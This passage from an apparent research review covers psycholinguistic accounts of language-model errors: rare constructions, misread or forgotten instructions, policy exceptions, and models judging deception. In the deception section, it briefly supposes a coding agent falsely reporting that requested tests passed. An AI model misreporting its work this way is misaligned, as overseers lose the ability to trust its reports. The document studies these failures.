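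Language models can learn some rare structures. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares embedded questions with a rarer construction, the pseudo-cleft ("What the nurse dropped was the tray"). The model learned the pseudo-cleft more slowly but ended up processing both constructions in the same way. According to *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), even fairly small models learn the formal properties of many rare constructions, but the evidence is mixed on whether the models understand what these constructions mean.

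It is also unclear which kind of rarity matters. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. In 24 of them, the trained model assigned higher probability to the ungrammatical sentences, and it had usually done so since early in training. For some of these, Manna and colleagues suggest that the ungrammatical sentences contain more common pairs of adjacent words, such as "What is". A sentence's structure can thus be rare while its word pairs are common, or the reverse, and a single measure of frequency would miss the difference.

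### Varying rarity on its own

No 2026 study seems to have compared rare but simple problems with common but demanding ones. Two come close by varying how common the words are.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tests the same 67 grammatical contrasts with common and rare vocabulary. Models had to give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability. The common words occur at least three times per million words of text, and the rarest less than once in six million. Switching from the common words to the rarest lowered the accuracy of seven models by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports a much sharper decline on rare words in another test, but also concludes that word frequency is not the main influence on how models learn syntax.

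Some effects are larger than the small average. When White and Arase asked six of the models directly whether sentences were acceptable, rare words lowered average accuracy on one kind of passive from 91 to 76 per cent. To reject such a sentence, the model has to know whether a rare verb can take an object. But accuracy rose by 5 points on sentences in which a relative clause puts a distracting noun near the verb, perhaps because common words offer more misleading associations. Rare words seem to reduce accuracy when the answer depends on knowing the word, and much less when it depends on the structure. Three native speakers also had trouble with the sentences containing rare words, so some of the decline comes from unclear test items.

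Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, found a larger effect on problems from GSM8K. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each problem in more common words and in rarer words, and kept the 738 pairs that all three annotators judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5 per cent of the versions with more common words and 63.6 per cent of those with rarer words. GPT-4o-mini and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters also scored about 8 percentage points higher on the more common wording. The two versions averaged 25.9 and 25.3 words, so length does not explain the gain.

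Unlike Williamson and colleagues, they asked every question both ways, so they could have detected losses. They report none, meaning that whenever a model solved the rarer version, it also solved the more common one. That is surprisingly consistent for 738 pairs. DeepSeek-V3's scores are also oddly low, given that the much smaller Qwen solved 84.5 per cent of the original problems in Williamson and colleagues' study. Something else about the prompts or the rephrasing may have made the problems harder.

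The more common versions were also slightly simpler, with grammatical trees averaging 5.0 levels deep, compared with 5.7 for the rarer versions. Lu and colleagues reply that frequency and depth were almost uncorrelated across the math problems (r = −0.04). In a separate translation task, they also compared 144 pairs of equal depth, and the more common wording still produced better translations. This is good evidence that familiar wording helps when complexity is held constant. But they did not raise complexity while keeping frequency fixed, so their results cannot show whether complexity has an effect of its own.

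### A fair forecasting test

A test that separates the two explanations needs four versions of each problem. In the examples below, the question is how much the second person spent if each item cost 4 dollars. The correct answer is always 28 dollars. An answer of 12 dollars would suggest that the model had connected "bought" to the wrong person.

| Version | Example | Errors if load is the cause | Errors if rarity is the cause |
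|---|---|---|---|
| Common, simple | The boy with 3 tickets met the girl. The girl bought 7 tickets. | Few | Few |
| Rare, simple | The beadle with 3 firkins met the cooper. The cooper bought 7 firkins. | Few | Many |
| Common, demanding | The girl that the boy with 3 tickets met bought 7 tickets. | Many | Few |
| Rare, demanding | The cooper that the beadle with 3 firkins met bought 7 firkins. | Many | Many |

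Current models would probably solve all four, so a real test would need more people and more clauses. Experimenters would also have to account for the demanding sentences' structure, which is rarer even when their words are common. They could count structures in the training text of an open model and choose simple and demanding ones that occur equally often. Or they could follow Qin and colleagues and train small models on text in which nested sentences are common. If the errors then disappeared, rarity would have been the cause. If they returned at deeper levels of nesting, even though the model had seen plenty of examples that deep, load would be the better explanation.

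To find out whether a complexity score is useful on ordinary problems, researchers should compare two forecasts of which ones a model will fail. The baseline would use only length, the number of arithmetic steps, and how common the words, patterns and answers are. McCoy and colleagues already included the lengths of the input and output in their statistical tests for this reason. The second forecast would add load:

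log odds of failure = a + b × length + c × steps + d × rarity + e × load

The researchers would choose the load measure in advance and make sure it doesn't indirectly count words. They would estimate the weights on one set of problems and predict failures on another, preferably from a different source. Testing on new material matters because the scores of Williamson and colleagues separated failures from successes on GSM8K but not on MultiArith.

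They could measure the improvement in the same way as for reading times, by how much more probability the second forecast gives to what happened. Suppose the baseline gives the model a 20 per cent chance of failing a problem, and adding load raises this to 40 per cent. The second forecast gains log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit, if the model fails, and loses log₂(0.8/0.6), or 0.42 bits, if it succeeds. Across many such problems, the load score would improve the forecast only if the model failed more than 29 per cent of them.

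## Following instructions and reading specifications

The instruction "Delete the records that the auditor that the manager flagged approved" nests one clause inside another. The manager flagged the auditor, and the auditor approved the records. But managers flag records more often than they flag auditors, so a reader who doesn't work out the structure could easily think the manager flagged the records.

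Suppose the manager flagged an auditor called Ruiz, who had approved records 1 to 40, and separately flagged records 35 to 50. On the structural reading, records 1 to 40 should be deleted. Someone who thinks the instruction refers to the records the manager flagged might delete 35 to 50 instead, wrongly removing records 41 to 50 and missing records 1 to 34.

The counting rule of Dependency Locality Theory (DLT) gives the instruction a peak integration cost of seven units at "approved", which the reader has to connect to both the auditor and the records. Splitting the instruction into "The manager flagged an auditor. Delete the records that this auditor approved" lowers the peak to two. DLT therefore predicts that the original is harder to read, but not which mistake a reader will make. Cue-based retrieval predicts that the reader may think the manager flagged the records, because at "flagged"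 the reader searches for something a manager could flag, and both "auditor" and "records" match.

Lossy-context surprisal predicts that a reader who has forgotten part of the opening and no longer expects a second verb will have trouble when it appears, but a reader who remembers every word will not. Noisy-channel inference predicts few misreadings, because the literal meaning is sensible and any other reading would require the writer to have misplaced a verb. If rarity causes errors, as McCoy and colleagues' work suggests, the double nesting is a risk simply because it is rare.

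Strong models would probably read this instruction correctly if it appeared alone. GPT-5 and o3 rarely misread doubly nested sentences, although the wrong noun was not the more plausible choice in those sentences. But real instructions also come with other requirements, long documents and a task to do.

### Slips and deliberate oddities

Correcting an odd instruction helps if the user made a mistake but does harm if the instruction was deliberate. For example, "Delete the successful payments and keep the failed ones" is probably a slip if it concerns a company's accounts, and an assistant would help by swapping the two or asking first. But an engineer collecting failed payments to study may mean exactly that, and swapping the two would destroy the data.

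On the noisy-channel account, readers should make fewer repairs when errors are rare. Errors are rarer in specifications, contracts and policies than in chat messages, because several people have usually checked the text. These documents also include unusual clauses on purpose, because the usual rule gave somebody the wrong result. A model that judges plausibility by ordinary text will repair these documents too readily.

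The best choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the writer meant the odd version, that deleting the wrong payments is a loss of 100 units, and that asking is a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 10 for swapping, 90 for obeying literally and 1 for asking, so asking is best even though the instruction is very probably a slip.

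### Ways to break an instruction

A model may break an instruction by misreading it, and only this kind of failure can be substitution. It may also understand the instruction but lose track of it while working, which is a failure of what psychologists call prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. It may keep track of a requirement but give priority to something else. Or it may be unable to do what it has understood, such as counting its own words.

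Few experiments separate these causes, but each should affect a model's behavior differently. A model that has misread a requirement should restate it wrongly when asked. A reminder should help a model that has forgotten the requirement, but not one that has misread it. If a model restates the requirement correctly just before violating it, misreading is unlikely, though researchers may need to examine its reasoning to tell whether the violation was a lapse or a choice.

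### The same requirement in different words

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the phrasing of a requirement affects how well models follow it. They gave models 100 short questions and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, changing only the sentence that set the length. A program counted the words. With "Answer using exactly N words", 11 models complied about half the time. The table shows how many percentage points compliance rose or fell with other wordings.

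| Wording | Change |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
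| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

The figures come from three related experiments, and the two figures for wordings with "total" come from nine of the models. In the original set of six wordings, the largest drop was 20.5 points.

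Negation does not explain why some wordings lost more points than others. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" has two negative elements and did as well as the plain version, while a wording with no negatives lost 18.2 points. Zhan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to length and to how late the number appears. Familiar phrasing may explain more. The three wordings that kept the phrase "exactly N words" lost the least, those with only "N words" lost more, and those that separated the number from "words" lost the most.

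If so, some of the correct answers may have come from a shallow heuristic. A model that ignored everything except "exactly eight words" would follow "Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words" perfectly. Experimenters could test for this by adding "Do not answer using exactly eight words", which such a model would get wrong. The pattern was noticed only after the results were in, and it does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 81 to 36 per cent when the number came at the end of the positive wording, but it was 83 per cent on "Avoid using any number of words other than N", where the number also comes last.

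In many of the errors, the model probably understood the requirement but miscounted. Others look more like misreadings. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", 9.3 per cent of answers had at most two words, compared with 0.5 per cent for the plain version. GPT-5.5 answered "Au" when asked for gold's chemical symbol in five words.

A second test required models to use a given keyword exactly once. Compliance fell from 77 per cent with a positive wording to 44 per cent with an avoidance wording. In most failures, the model left the keyword out, as though "avoid" applied to the keyword itself. The two Claude models tested were hardly affected, while GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70 to 9 per cent. When models had to answer in a strict data format, compliance was higher with the avoidance wording, but GPT-4o mini accounted for almost all of that gain.

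People had no such trouble. All five annotators took "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words. The good-enough view fits the results best, since it allows for readers who rely on a familiar phrase. DLT predicts little difficulty in such short sentences, and they contain nothing implausible for noisy-channel inference to repair. A count of instructions predicts no differences, because there was always only one instruction. The models had little chance to count words before answering, since GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning turned off and all answers were limited to 120 tokens.

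### Remembering a requirement during another task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, borrowed predictions from research on prospective memory. People are more likely to forget an intention when they are busy with something demanding, when nothing prominent reminds them, and when they have to act later instead of continuously. Mittal added a second task to 90 prompts from IFEval, a standard test of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a set phrase. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, one to five maths problems, or an article to summarise.

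OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 met 86 to 89 per cent of the requirements when given no added task. Mittal summarises the drop when tasks were added as 2 to 21 per cent, and the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Five maths problems caused the largest drop for all three models. But DeepSeek and Llama did better with three problems than with one, so the number of problems does not fully predict the drop.

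Compliance fell most for requirements that apply at the end of a response. Adding one maths problem reduced DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending by 50 percentage points, and the other two models' by 17. Compliance with rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding commas, fell little. However, each type of requirement had only six prompts, and a later experiment showed the pattern less clearly. When Mittal combined up to five requirements, DeepSeek and Llama added a postscript at least 98 per cent of the time, even though a postscript also comes at the end.

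Some failures look like disagreements about which part of the response the requirement covered. One prompt asked for a rap song ending in "Peace!" with no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary below. The program counted this as a failure, although the requirement appeared in a sentence about the song. Another prompt asked for three bullet points naming a dog and then posed a maths problem. The program failed o4-mini for also using a list in its working.

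Mittal sorted the 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a requirement it had met before. In 55, the model kept to the requirement in the first task and dropped it in the second. In 51, it replaced the required format in the second task, and in 44, it produced the required ending and then continued. A model could do any of these because it forgot the requirement, or because it took the requirement to apply only to the first task, in which case it may have understood the user.

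A more prominent format raised compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent. It put the requirement under a heading in capitals and ended with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. But it also removed the original writing task, so the model had less to do and no other task to confuse with the requirement. This may explain why compliance was often higher than with no added task. In the experiment with combined requirements, the reminder was the only change. It raised average compliance by 2 to 6 points, but in some conditions it lowered compliance by 20 points or more.

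Prospective-memory theory therefore predicted the general direction of the results, but the evidence for forgetting is weaker than the headline figures make it look. Theories of sentence comprehension do not directly address intentions that a reader must carry out later. Decay theories fit poorly because the instruction stays in the context window. Interference theories fit better if the added task competes with the instruction for attention. Mittal's own explanation is similar, but she did not examine the models' attention.

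### How many instructions a model can follow

If a model follows each of ten instructions 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, it will follow all ten only 60 per cent of the time. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of calculation predicts how often models follow all their instructions. They kept the tasks the same while varying the number of instructions, with up to ten compatible requirements for writing tasks and up to six style rules for programming tasks.

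Multiplying the success rates measured for each instruction alone missed the actual rate of following ten writing requirements together by 34 points on average. Multiplying the rates measured when the instructions were given together reduced the error to 2 points, which indicates that instructions became harder to follow in combination. In one extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97 per cent of the time when it was the only style rule, but only 2 per cent when there were six. Another of the six rules required a licence notice, so long lines in the notice may have contributed to the drop.

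A formula that used only the number of instructions, n, did almost as well:

log odds of following all instructions = a + b × n

In one set of results, answers followed every instruction 57.4 per cent of the time when there were five and 21.3 per cent when there were ten. A line through those two points, on the log-odds scale, predicts 41 per cent for seven. Harada and colleagues fitted the formula to each of six models, then predicted success rates for combinations of instructions left out of the fitting. The average error was 4 percentage points for five writing instructions and 2 points for ten. Also accounting for which instructions were present improved the forecasts by at most 2 points. Forecasts for ten instructions were off by 15 points when the formula was fitted only to results with five or fewer.

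These forecasts concern average success rates, not which particular answers will fail. They are still a baseline for any theory of load, which would have to predict better than counting requirements does. Measured compliance also depended on the checker. GPT-4o passed 65.7 per cent of the answers with ten requirements, whereas the program passed 21.3 per cent.

Real agents often receive much longer instructions. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 applications, with an average of 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. The best models met about 60 per cent of the requirements, but met every requirement for only 27 per cent of the instructions. When instructions exceeded 6,000 words, models almost never met every requirement. Longer instructions also tended to contain more requirements, so the data do not show whether length has an effect of its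 own.

At a 60 per cent success rate per requirement, a model whose failures were independent would satisfy every requirement in a typical set of 12 about once in 500 attempts. The actual rate was far higher, partly because some instructions had fewer requirements or included conditions that did not apply. Failures probably also clustered in certain instructions, which a plain count would not show.

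Requirements with a condition, such as using a certain format only if the answer includes code, were much harder to meet than plain ones. GPT-4o met 35 per cent of them, compared with 58 per cent of plain requirements. Qi and colleagues then took each conditional requirement that a model had failed and removed the condition, so that the requirement always applied. If the model now complied, they attributed the original failure to misjudging the condition. By this measure, models misjudged the condition in more than 30 per cent of the failures and failed to do what was required in the rest. The 30 per cent figure may be too high because the study retested only failures, as Williamson and colleagues did with their maths problems.

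*Test, then Route* (2026), a newer study of a much smaller model, supports the distinction. It reports that a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has separate representations for whether a condition holds and what action should follow. The first carried over between languages and kinds of rule, but the second was tied to the particular words for the action. A model could therefore judge a condition correctly and still act wrongly.

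Reasoning helps models follow several instructions at once, though sometimes only a little. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 checked the instructions one by one and did better than DeepSeek-V3. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 600 business queries, using another language model as the judge. They counted 1,202 instruction violations without reasoning and 1,094 with it, a reduction of 9 per cent.

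### Where an instruction sits in a file

Coding agents read configuration files that list a project's conventions. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested whether long files, or rules buried in the middle, lower compliance, as developers often assume. The study ran 1,650 sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One rule required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". This rule is hard to misread, and the agents never added the comment without it.

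| What varied | Compliance |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position: top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Files: one, two or four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 64%, 64% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. For length and contradiction, a further analysis found evidence against any effect in the range tested. For position and the number of files, the experiment could have missed effects smaller than about 6 points.

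Theories that attribute errors to distance did not predict the results for position, and theories of interference did not predict the result for the contradictory rule. Counting the rules in a file would not have helped much either, since results were about the same for files of 25 and 500 lines. That range of lengths was narrow, though, compared with the thousands of words in some of the instructions that Qi and colleagues tested. The lack of a position effect suggests that the 18-point loss in the word-count test was due more to the sentence's phrasing than to the number's position.

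Compliance did decline within a session. The odds of adding the comment fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80 per cent compliance would fall to about 63 per cent after 15 more functions. McMillan did not predict this pattern but noticed it during the analysis. Compliance declined steeply when agents built an analytics page but showed no steady decline when they added a login system. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first one came by the fourth function, so the agents did not simply forget the rule gradually.

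The agents complied 45 per cent of the time when they reorganised an existing page menu and 71 per cent when they built the analytics page. They may have complied less on the menu because they copied the style of the existing code, where many functions lacked the comment. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and McMillan warns against generalising from one pair. Agents explicitly mentioned the rule in about a tenth of sessions, and in those sessions they still left the comment out of 28 per cent of the functions. These omissions were probably not misreadings, but the data do not show whether the agents forgot the rule or gave it low priority.

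### Policies with exceptions

Exceptions make a document harder to apply because a rule that generally applies may not apply to the case at hand. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which rules of a written policy a chatbot had broken, using 1,000 conversations and policies with about 21 rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named exactly the right set of rules 54.0 per cent of the time when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3 per cent when some rules were exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9 per cent when the policy was also rewritten in invented terms.

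Getting every rule right is a strict standard. If all the policies had 21 rules and errors were independent, the three scores would mean that the models got about 97, 95 and 91 per cent of individual rules right. The exceptions and conditions also added rules, so we could predict part of the first drop just by counting rules. We could not predict the second drop that way, because the invented terms kept the same underlying structure. Familiarity predicts the second drop, although the models also had to learn and keep track of new definitions.

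Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested chains of exceptions. In their invented law, a spacecraft pilot needs a licence and 500 flight hours, unless the pilot is at least 60. That exemption does not apply to orbital missions, but anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. A pilot therefore meets this requirement if

(licence and 500 hours) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

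In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran the other seven cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. For example, it rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. GPT-5.4 got every case right. On real immigration rules with fewer layers of exceptions, all the leading models tested scored 100 per cent.

The case of the 59-year-old needs only one comparison, because 1,000 hours is enough. The hard part is seeing that the last exemption applies independently. A model would reject this applicant if it took the exemption to cover only older pilots, or if it relied on the usual rule that pilots need a licence. In both cases, the model would be applying a plausible general rule instead of a deliberate exception. The number of rules cannot explain why one model failed on the same text that another applied perfectly, though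 DLT might predict that the wording of a long chain is hard to process.

When a more detailed prompt told the model to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from none to 20. The prompt seems to have made the model more likely to grant exemptions but no better at deciding which ones applied. By April, Opus 4.6 got only about one case in 68 wrong, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues sell a competing rule engine, but their finding that the errors largely disappeared within a month does not favour their product. It also means that a forecast of failures may hold only for the model as it was on a particular date.

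### Turning text into formal rules

Errors are easier to classify when a model translates a document into a formal language. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns sentences about who may use which data into rules that a computer can enforce. A fixed grammar prevented formatting errors, so the remaining 31 errors were errors of reading. In 18 of them, the model recorded a permission or duty only as one thing belonging to another. Translating the rules back into English and comparing them with the original sentences revealed 17 of those 18 errors.

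*TLA+-Bench* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about software specifications. Three leading models failed 270 times to write a correct formal specification from a description. In 64 per cent of the failures, the specification was well formed but used different names from those the test expected, which the paper takes as evidence that the models had understood the description. That inference is too generous, because a well-formed specification with the wrong names can also misstate what the system should do. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* gives examples of programs that followed the required grammar but joined two conditions with the wrong logical connective.

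### Predicting failures before they happen

None of these studies used a theory of sentence comprehension to forecast which instructions a model would break. Mittal came closest, but used a theory of how people remember intentions. Harada and colleagues made forecasts for unseen combinations of instructions, but based them on the number of instructions.

A psycholinguistic forecast would require scoring each clause in advance, for example by its DLT cost or by the number of earlier nouns that could fit its verb. As with the maths problems, it would then have to be more accurate than a forecast based on length, rarity and the number of instructions. The instruction about the auditor could be varied to make one set of test items. Replacing "records" with "contractors" would make the wrong noun more like the right one without changing the DLT cost. Replacing it with "sunsets" would make the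 wrong reading implausible.

The studies also did not compare helpful repair with harmful substitution. A direct test would put the same odd clause in two versions of a specification. In one, the rest of the document would show that the clause was a slip, such as through a worked example that contradicted it. In the other, a note would explain why the clause was there. A model that repaired the clause only in the first version would be using the context sensibly. A model that repaired it in both would be favoring what is usual over what the document states.

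## Detecting deception

A reader who judges statements by their plausibility will miss many lies, because liars usually try to say something plausible. Careful reading helps only partly. If a coding agent reports "All the tests that the reviewer requested passed", a reader who parses the sentence correctly knows what the agent claimed, but needs other evidence to find out that the claim is false, such as the test log or a contradiction elsewhere in the report.

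*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) defines a statement as deceptive if it misrepresents what its author believes. A false statement can therefore be honest, if its author believes it. Someone who thinks the Sun circles the Earth, but writes the opposite to seem well informed, is being deceptive even though the statement is accurate. Judging honesty requires working out what the author believes, but a judge may instead answer the easier question of whether the statement sounds right.

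People show a truth bias, meaning they judge statements to be true or honest more often than the statements are. Theories of limited comprehension can explain only part of this bias.

### Missing a false detail

In the Moses illusion, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though the ark was Noah's. Good-enough processing explains it well. Moses belongs to the same general topic as Noah, so a reader who checks only whether the parts of the question fit together finds nothing wrong. A name from an unrelated topic, such as Napoleon, should be easier to catch.

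An answer of "two" doesn't prove that someone missed the error, since a cooperative person might notice it and answer the intended question anyway. To address this, *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) warned ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, that some questions contained errors, and told them to reply "wrong" to those. One question asked in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat. A model that names the strip despite the warning has probably missed the error, provided it also answers that Snoopy is a dog when asked directly.

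*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) reports a related failure, in which models struggle to reject false claims that a sentence takes for granted. For example, "When did the senator resign?" presupposes that the senator resigned. Someone who wants to mislead can presuppose a false claim in this way without prompting the reader to check it.

### Whether disbelief takes effort

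Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, proposed that people accept a claim as they understand it and can reject it only afterward. They took this idea from Spinoza. Descartes had held that people can understand a claim without believing or disbelieving it. On the Spinozan model, people mark only false claims in memory and treat anything unmarked as true. Cognitive load should therefore make them remember false claims as true, but not true claims as false. On the Cartesian model, people mark both kinds, so load should impair memory for whether a claim was true or false in either case.

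Gilbert and his colleagues showed people invented definitions of supposedly Hopi words, such as "A monishna is a star". A signal then showed whether the definition was true or false, and on some trials an unrelated task interrupted people as they took this in. In a later test, the interruptions had reduced correct answers about false statements but not about true ones.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993), participants read a crime report in which some statements were labeled as false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some participants also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits as they read. These distracted readers recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the false statements made it seem worse. Undistracted readers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years, respectively.

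Later experiments found the effect only for some statements. *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, a review by Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), reports that Hasson and colleagues found it for "this person walks barefoot to work" but not for "this person is liberal", which is informative even when false. Richter and colleagues found it only when people knew little about the subject.

Nadarevic and Erdfelder also argue that the usual score mixes memory with guessing. If people remember the label with probability m, and otherwise guess "true" with probability g, their scores are

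correct on true statements = m + (1 − m) × g

correct on false statements = m + (1 − m) × (1 − g)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that load lowers m from 0.6 to 0.4 for both kinds of statement, and that g is 0.9. Accuracy then falls from 96 to 94 per cent on true statements and from 64 to 46 per cent on false ones. These scores would seem to confirm Gilbert's account, even though load had harmed memory for both labels equally.

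After separating guessing from memory, Nadarevic and Erdfelder found that cognitive load impaired memory for both labels in an experiment with 65 students and trivia statements. With the Hopi statements, load impaired memory only for "true" labels, the opposite of Gilbert's prediction. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, had 208 people study claims about fictitious brands without load. Participants remembered "true" and "false" labels equally well, regardless of which label was more common. On the Spinozan model, they should have remembered "false" labels better, because people mark only false claims.

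Plausibility may explain the guesses. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. When the claims were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than true ones for false. When the claims were implausible, they made the second error more often. This reversal should occur if people forget a claim's label and guess from plausibility, but not if they accept every claim at first.

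The crime-report results are harder to explain as guessing on a memory test, because the false details affected the prison sentences people recommended. *Belief*, a philosophical defence of the Spinozan view, takes this as evidence that people later reason from information they accepted while distracted. But on either model, the details would also influence a distracted reader who never took in the "false" labels.

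### Expecting honesty

Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, published in 2014, explains truth bias as a reasonable response to experience, since most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. People become suspicious when something prompts them to, such as a hidden motive, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else.

A person who believes everything is right 95 per cent of the time if 95 of every 100 statements are honest, but only 50 per cent of the time in an experiment where half the statements are lies. Such experiments can make a sensible habit look like incompetence, although the habit becomes harmful where lies are common or a single lie does great damage.

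| Account | Why people accept a false claim | Expected effect of load | Is it a theory of limited comprehension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-enough processing, as in the Moses illusion | They don't check a detail that fits the topic | They miss more details | Yes |
| Gilbert's account | They have understood the claim but not yet rejected it | They accept more false claims | No, although it is a theory of limited capacity |
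| Truth-default theory | They have no reason to suspect a lie | None, unless load hides a reason for suspicion | No |

### Treating accuracy as honesty

To test models on dishonesty and not just falsehood, Velutharambath and colleagues collected texts whose writers' beliefs they knew. In the later version of their study, 526 German speakers and 422 English speakers each chose a statement they strongly believed, then wrote one argument for it and one for its opposite. The second argument was deceptive by definition. The researchers offered a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that a public forum would display them.

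The experimenters asked GPT-4o-mini and three open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, whether each author was lying. The prompt explained that authors could hold false beliefs and that intention mattered more than accuracy. All four models still strongly tended to call the authors honest.

Mistral-7B, one of the open models, judged four arguments about camels. Two authors wrote that the humps store fat, and two that they store water. In each pair, one author believed the claim and the other did not. Mistral labelled all four honest and described both claims as accurate, although they contradict each other. When it wrongly labelled a liar honest, its explanations often cited an honest tone, emotion or coherence. When it wrongly labelled an honest author deceptive, the most common explanation was that the text misrepresented the facts.

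This resembles substitution, because Mistral answered an easier question than the one the experimenters asked. But "Camels store water in their humps" is a simple sentence, and working out its structure would not have revealed what the author believed.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) found that models relied on other surface cues. It tested three models on courtroom testimony, descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked, and hotel reviews. The table shows how often the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was right when its explanation mentioned a given cue.

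| Cue mentioned | Courtroom testimony | Descriptions of people | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific details, or a lack of them | 86% of 29 | 58% of 52 | 65% of 1,091 |
| Vagueness | 79% of 14 | 31% of 16 | 63% of 117 |
| Hesitation and filler words | 84% of 25 | 61% of 28 | Not used |
| Justifying oneself | 43% of 23 | 69% of 13 | 42% of 27 |

Llama mentioned vagueness when judging 16 descriptions and took it as a sign of lying every time, but 11 of those speakers were honest. In one honest description that a model called deceptive, the speaker referred to "that whole reason" without saying what the reason was, as people often do in conversation. Many of the cues the models used come from psychological theories of lying, which hold, for example, that the effort of inventing a story makes liars hesitate and leave out detail. The models applied these cues to situations where the cues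 don't work well.

The models wrote their explanations after giving a verdict, so the cues they mentioned may not be the ones that determined it. Asking for explanations also lowered all three models' performance on the courtroom testimony and helped only occasionally elsewhere.

### Changing the bias without detecting more lies

A judge can become more suspicious without getting better at telling lies from truths. When half the statements are lies,

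accuracy = (share of truths believed + share of lies caught) / 2

If half the statements are lies, a judge who can't tell truths from lies will be right about half the time, however many statements they call honest. A judge who calls 88 per cent of statements honest believes 88 per cent of truths and catches 12 per cent of lies, while one who calls 32 per cent honest believes 32 per cent of truths and catches 68 per cent of lies.

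In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) found roughly this pattern when they gave models psychological theories of deception to work from. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 700 statements from five collections. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories, once with a description of the theory's principles and once with relevant passages from the research added, making 39,200 judgments in total.

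Average accuracy was 54.6 per cent, about the same as people usually achieve, and ranged only from 50.9 to 58.8 per cent across theories. The share of statements that the models called honest varied far more. It was 32.2 per cent under the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, and 88.1 per cent under truth-default theory. Adding the research passages left accuracy unchanged and reduced the share called honest by less than 3 percentage points. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they lacked useful evidence, but did not give them better evidence.

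Every condition described a theory, so the experiment can't show how these models would have done without one. The smaller collections also may not have been evenly split between lies and truths. Accuracy on the cheating interviews ranged from about 30 to 73 per cent, and a strong truth bias alone would have raised it if most of the students who denied cheating were honest. Levine proposed truth-default theory, but he took no part in building the system or calculating the results.

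Prompts and model size had similar effects in Velutharambath and colleagues' study. Asking small models to reason step by step made them call more authors deceptive. With GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the truth bias returned under every prompt. Changing the prompt or the model size did little to improve detection in the arguments about beliefs. The best scores on a combined measure of precision and recall were mostly between 0.53 and 0.57, while random guessing scores about 0.5. One prompt scored 0.73, but mainly because the model called every text deceptive.

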